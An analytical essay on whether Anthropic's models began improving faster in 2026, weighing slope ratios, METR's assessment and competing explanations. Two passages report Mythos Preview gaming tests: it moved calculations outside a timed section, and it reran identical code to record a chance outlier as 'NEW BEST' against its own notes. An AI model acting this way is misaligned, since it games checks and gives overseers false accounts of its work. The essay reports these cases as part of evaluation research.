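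Anthropic had to decide whether the model crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling severe risks. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically speeds up progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic was concerned about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Faster progress alone would not cross the threshold, because it can also come from hiring people or buying chips.

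Anthropic's older tests couldn't settle the question. They were research tasks with thresholds set in hours of human work, and a model that failed them was clearly too weak to automate research. Mythos Preview passed almost all the thresholds, but so had the models just before it. Mythos Preview also cheated in two new ways. For example, in a test of how much it could speed up a program, it moved the calculations outside the part being timed. Anthropic excluded those runs.

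Anthropic therefore measured how fast its models were improving for the first time. If they were not improving any faster than before, AI could not have doubled the pace of progress, but if they were, Anthropic would still have to find out why.

### The index and its slope ratios

The Anthropic ECI (AECI) uses the same equation as Epoch AI's index, but most of its several hundred benchmarks are internal. It covers roughly 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data. Anthropic fits all the data together to put the scores on one scale, but only a few models and benchmarks link the internal data to the public data. AECI scores are therefore not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

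To look for an acceleration, Anthropic took the best score for each of its models and kept only the scores that beat those of all its earlier models. It then split this frontier series at a breakpoint, fitted a line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this three times, once with the breakpoint at each of the three models before the latest release. The ratios were between 1.86 and 4.3.

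A single high score can produce a range that wide. Suppose a company's best score has been rising by 12 points a year, and its newest model lands 6 points above that trend. If the analyst puts the break two months before the new model, the expected gain since then is 2 points and the actual gain is 8, so progress seems four times as fast. If the analyst puts it six months before, the expected gain is 6 points and the actual gain is 12, so progress seems twice as fast. Neither figure shows whether the next model will continue at the new rate.

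Anthropic checked the result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the slope ratio stayed fairly stable. It also ran a walk-forward analysis, rebuilding the index at each past release date from the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. This is a sensible precaution because a similar two-line method detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulated series that Ho and colleagues generated without one.

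The score for Mythos Preview was uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for it, so few helped to place it on the scale. Anthropic estimated the error by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the error bars for Mythos Preview were large. But Anthropic was most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. It concluded that its models' trajectory had bent upwards, but said it didn't know whether the new trend would continue.

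### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic's main evidence against automation was everyday experience. Its Responsible Scaling Officer talked to employees, watched how they worked and judged that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one of the failures described in the system card, Mythos Preview made a program faster, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which timed identical code again to get a fast time by chance. It then recorded an outlier as "NEW BEST", although its own notes gave a slower typical time.

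Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements to the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but it didn't hold those discussions this time. In a separate poll, technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with the model than without any AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold.

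The company gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. Employees who had worked on Mythos Preview said that people had made the important advances without much help from the weaker AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to share, because the research details were sensitive. It gave external reviewers some more information.

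Timing was another reason. Only earlier models could have helped to build Mythos Preview, and its own contribution would appear in its successors.

Anthropic also argued that a fourfold uplift for individuals would speed up progress less than twofold, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the speed of progress would require an uplift of roughly 40-fold, about ten times what it observed. If the relation is a simple power law, a fourfold uplift makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula, with computing power held constant, gives 2.1 times. Anthropic's argument therefore depended heavily on how individual uplift converts into faster progress, which nobody has measured well.

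Finally, several employees reported in the first weeks that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledged that its follow-up was biased because it had investigated only the positive claims. It concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

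Outside critics doubted both the fourfold figure and the focus on replacing researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI at all if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considers this very unlikely. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Anthropic's April case was open to much the same objection, although it discussed the possibility and called it unlikely.

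### Four explanations available in April

One possible explanation for the jump was Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, whose title gives its estimate of the jump from Opus 4.6, raises the possibility that Anthropic trained its models more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones. The writer Ramez Naam used Claude Opus to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public ECI, where the model appeared to be on trend. If the internal benchmarks were the cause, Anthropic's later models should also have stayed close to the public trend.

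But a model can be on the public trend and still be a real jump for its developer. The AECI trend compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's own earlier models, while the public trend follows whichever company is ahead, which since 2024 had usually been OpenAI. Naam's result therefore also supported a second explanation, that Anthropic was catching up. If so, its progress should have slowed once it caught up.

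A third possibility was an unusually large training run. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than the Opus family. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that the jump could then be temporary, with progress slowing again in later models as computing power returned to its trend. It found no reliable estimates of the computing power behind Anthropic's recent models, so nobody outside the company could test this at the time.

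If Anthropic had instead made a lasting shift to faster progress, each new model would be further above the old trend than the one before. We could not tell this apart from a one-off jump using the results of only one model.

### Mixed evidence from May to October

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored about 1.0 point above the old AECI trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. This seemed to count against a new pace, since Opus 4.7 should have been much further above the trend if the whole company had moved to a higher level or a faster pace. But Opus 4.7 belonged to the smaller Opus family, so the two models were not directly comparable.

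The slope-ratio method would have excluded Opus 4.7 in any case. Anthropic's calculation includes only models in the frontier series, and Opus 4.7 did not join that series because it scored below Mythos Preview. The method therefore can't be used to detect a disappointing successor. An analyst who wants to know whether a jump lasts should also track each model family separately.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. That supported Anthropic's decision to restrict access, but a lead in one field is weak evidence about the overall pace of AI progress. METR's time horizon estimate for an early version of the model was too uncertain to settle whether that pace had changed.

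In June, Claude Fable 5 narrowly took the public ECI record from OpenAI. The evidence at that time best fit the view that Anthropic had caught up.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this conclusion because its most concrete tests were saturating. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly" overstated the productivity gain.

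Estimates of the acceleration then rose. Mowshowitz recounts that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, put it at 1.5-fold or more, and that the card for the smaller Haiku model put it at about 1.7-fold. These figures don't show that the pace was still increasing, because each estimate used different data. In its filing to go public at the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI.

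### METR's November assessment

METR published its own findings on 5 November, after a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people had studied Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free for the work.

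METR also received scores for models that Anthropic had not released, which supplied the later data points that nobody had in April. They mattered because the public models' scores alone could be explained by one jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate of improvement before or after it. METR dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees gained access to it, which avoided some of the distortion caused by delayed releases.

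Readers can check only part of the case. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR reported that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions mattered. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have ended the argument.

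These are METR's estimates of how fast Anthropic's AECI scores have risen since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Ratio of new rate to old |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only errors in the models' scores, not the choice of models. Changing the assumed spread of task difficulty can put the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted about equally well. The figure of 1.4 lies outside the interval. To explain it, METR suggested that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks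 than its rivals'.

The choice of baseline also matters, because Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025 that could make the later rate look faster. AP (2026) described the pace as about twice that of a year earlier, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the past year with the year before. Bot Mutiny, Brinsa and Mowshowitz all give the longer baseline, which begins in March 2024.

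Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they said a ratio nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. They drew on the redacted evidence and the AECI. Mowshowitz reports that the judgement went against what people at METR had expected, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. This makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for the result.

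METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and its reasons are largely redacted.

Anthropic's researchers did not agree on the cause either. dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR quoted eleven of them. Two mentioned hiring, and one of those called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. Another interviewee told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them.

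METR's review of the August risk report showed that Anthropic had been closer to its threshold than the public version suggested. Brinsa writes that the company's central estimate in the private version was just under 2 and one of its leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic considered its estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

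Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

### Google DeepMind's different result

In October Google DeepMind had reported no significant end-to-end acceleration in its own research. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but Gemini 4 Argon scored above trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

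This was close to Anthropic's position in April. Both companies had a model above trend, both attributed it to something other than automation, and neither published enough for outsiders to confirm the explanation. Google DeepMind's result shows that a company can use AI heavily for coding without measurably speeding up progress. But the result came from the company's own index, and no outside team had examined the data as METR did at Anthropic.

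In late November Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He gave no figure for the pace of progress, so his remark can't overturn the October measurement. Repeating the October analysis with the models released since then would give much better evidence of a change.

### Replies from sceptics

In November 2026, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2024) accepted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, that Anthropic had sped up, but questioned the explanation. The overall ECI record began to rise faster in 2024, which Epoch AI linked to reasoning models. OpenAI's models sped up then, but Anthropic's did not until late 2025. Each company's rate roughly doubled once. Anthropic may have been late to adopt the large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI began in 2024, in which case coding agents are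 not needed to explain the change.

Comparing developers in this way is a good test of whether a new training method caused a break. The argument also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. The timing makes AI a poor explanation for the start of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not get wide access to Mythos Preview until 24 February 2026, so it can't have caused a change that began the previous October.

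If AI assistance now drives progress, OpenAI's progress should have sped up a second time, since its staff also use advanced coding agents. The evidence is unclear. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September, when Epoch AI's trend line was at about 166 or lower. One of the model's two published scores, 169, is weak evidence of a second acceleration, but the other, 166, is close to the trend.

dprkay redrew METR's graph with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data well. If the faster slope began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available, to allow time for the model to affect research, the ratio was 1.69. dprkay agreed with METR that the jump could not be the whole story, and suspected that the pace had been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. Another of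 dprkay's suggestions was that the error bars were wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

### How the April explanations fared

| Explanation in April | What it predicted | Evidence by mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmarks | Later models stay near the public trend | Fable 5.2 scored 6 points above it |
| Catching up | Progress slows once Anthropic draws level | Anthropic took the record in June and then extended it |
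| A larger training run | One jump, then the old rate | Unreleased models kept improving faster |
| A lasting faster pace | Models keep moving further above the old trend | METR estimated 1.9 times the old rate |

The choice of benchmarks now looks like the least likely full explanation of the acceleration. Nostalgebraist saw Anthropic's acceleration in the ordinary ECI, without using any internal benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2, released four days after METR's report, provides another public check. It scored 11.5 points more than Fable 5 had five months earlier, a rate of about 28 points a year, compared with 14 on Epoch AI's trend line. If both scores have errors as large as Epoch AI estimated for Fable 5, and the errors are independent, the 90% interval is roughly 17 to 39 points a year. Epoch AI also changed its method between the two scores, so this is only supporting evidence.

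Catching up explains Anthropic's progress in the spring well, but not its progress afterward. Anthropic caught up with its rivals in June and kept improving quickly, whereas a company that had only been copying them should have slowed to their pace. Nostalgebraist's version avoids this problem because it concerns the rate of progress rather than the level. A company that adopts a better training method late can still overtake the leader if it was improving faster before the switch, as nostalgebraist says Anthropic was.

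The size of Mythos Preview probably still accounts for part of its lead. On dprkay's graph, the new AECI trend rises by about 29 points a year, which puts the old one at about 15. If the faster pace began in October 2025, a model on the new trend would have been 5 to 7 points above the old one by the time Mythos Preview appeared. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above, which fits the new trend without any extra jump. But Opus 4.7 should then have been at least as far above the old trend, and it was only 1.0 point above. A smaller change in slope, combined with a gain from Mythos Preview's size, would explain both scores.

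The evidence therefore best supports a lasting faster pace, although nobody could have been confident of it in April. That month's range of slope ratios included the later estimate only because it was so wide. The ratio could still be as low as 1.1 under METR's own analysis choices, and the evidence covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's progress on such tasks has probably sped up, but it is much less certain that its pace has doubled.

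### Whether AI caused it

Anthropic's reasons for not crediting AI have held up fairly well for Mythos Preview itself. METR also thought that other factors had contributed to the early acceleration, and found that AI still could not independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. But those reasons concerned work Anthropic had already finished, so they gave little indication of how much Mythos Preview and its successors would speed up later work.

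METR's central estimates imply that AI was still less than doubling the pace of progress in October 2026. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. With the same 80% share, the result is about 1.2 times at METR's lower figure of 1.3 and 2.6 times at its upper figure of 3.

Cotra nevertheless thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Since July, the company's policy had applied when overall progress was twice as fast as before and AI was a plausible cause, even if AI did not account for the entire doubling. But the policy compares the new pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's baseline included Anthropic's slow period, so the ratio under the policy could be lower than 1.9.

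Cotra also worked backwards from METR's result to estimate the uplift, or gain in researchers' productivity, that it would require. If better methods and more computing power for training both contribute to capability, doubling the overall pace through methods alone requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally to that improvement, researchers must be four to nine times as productive to achieve it. Cotra raised this to about ten times because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She noted that Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about twelve times.

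The match is weaker confirmation than it looks. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it can show that this explanation is consistent but not that it is right.

Pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning, could help to separate the causes. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If late adoption of reinforcement learning explains the acceleration, the AECI should bend in late 2025 while pretraining loss stays on trend. A bend in both would point to better pretraining as well. Neither pattern would show whether people or AI systems made the improvements. That still depends on interviews, records of work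 and the evidence that Anthropic redacted.
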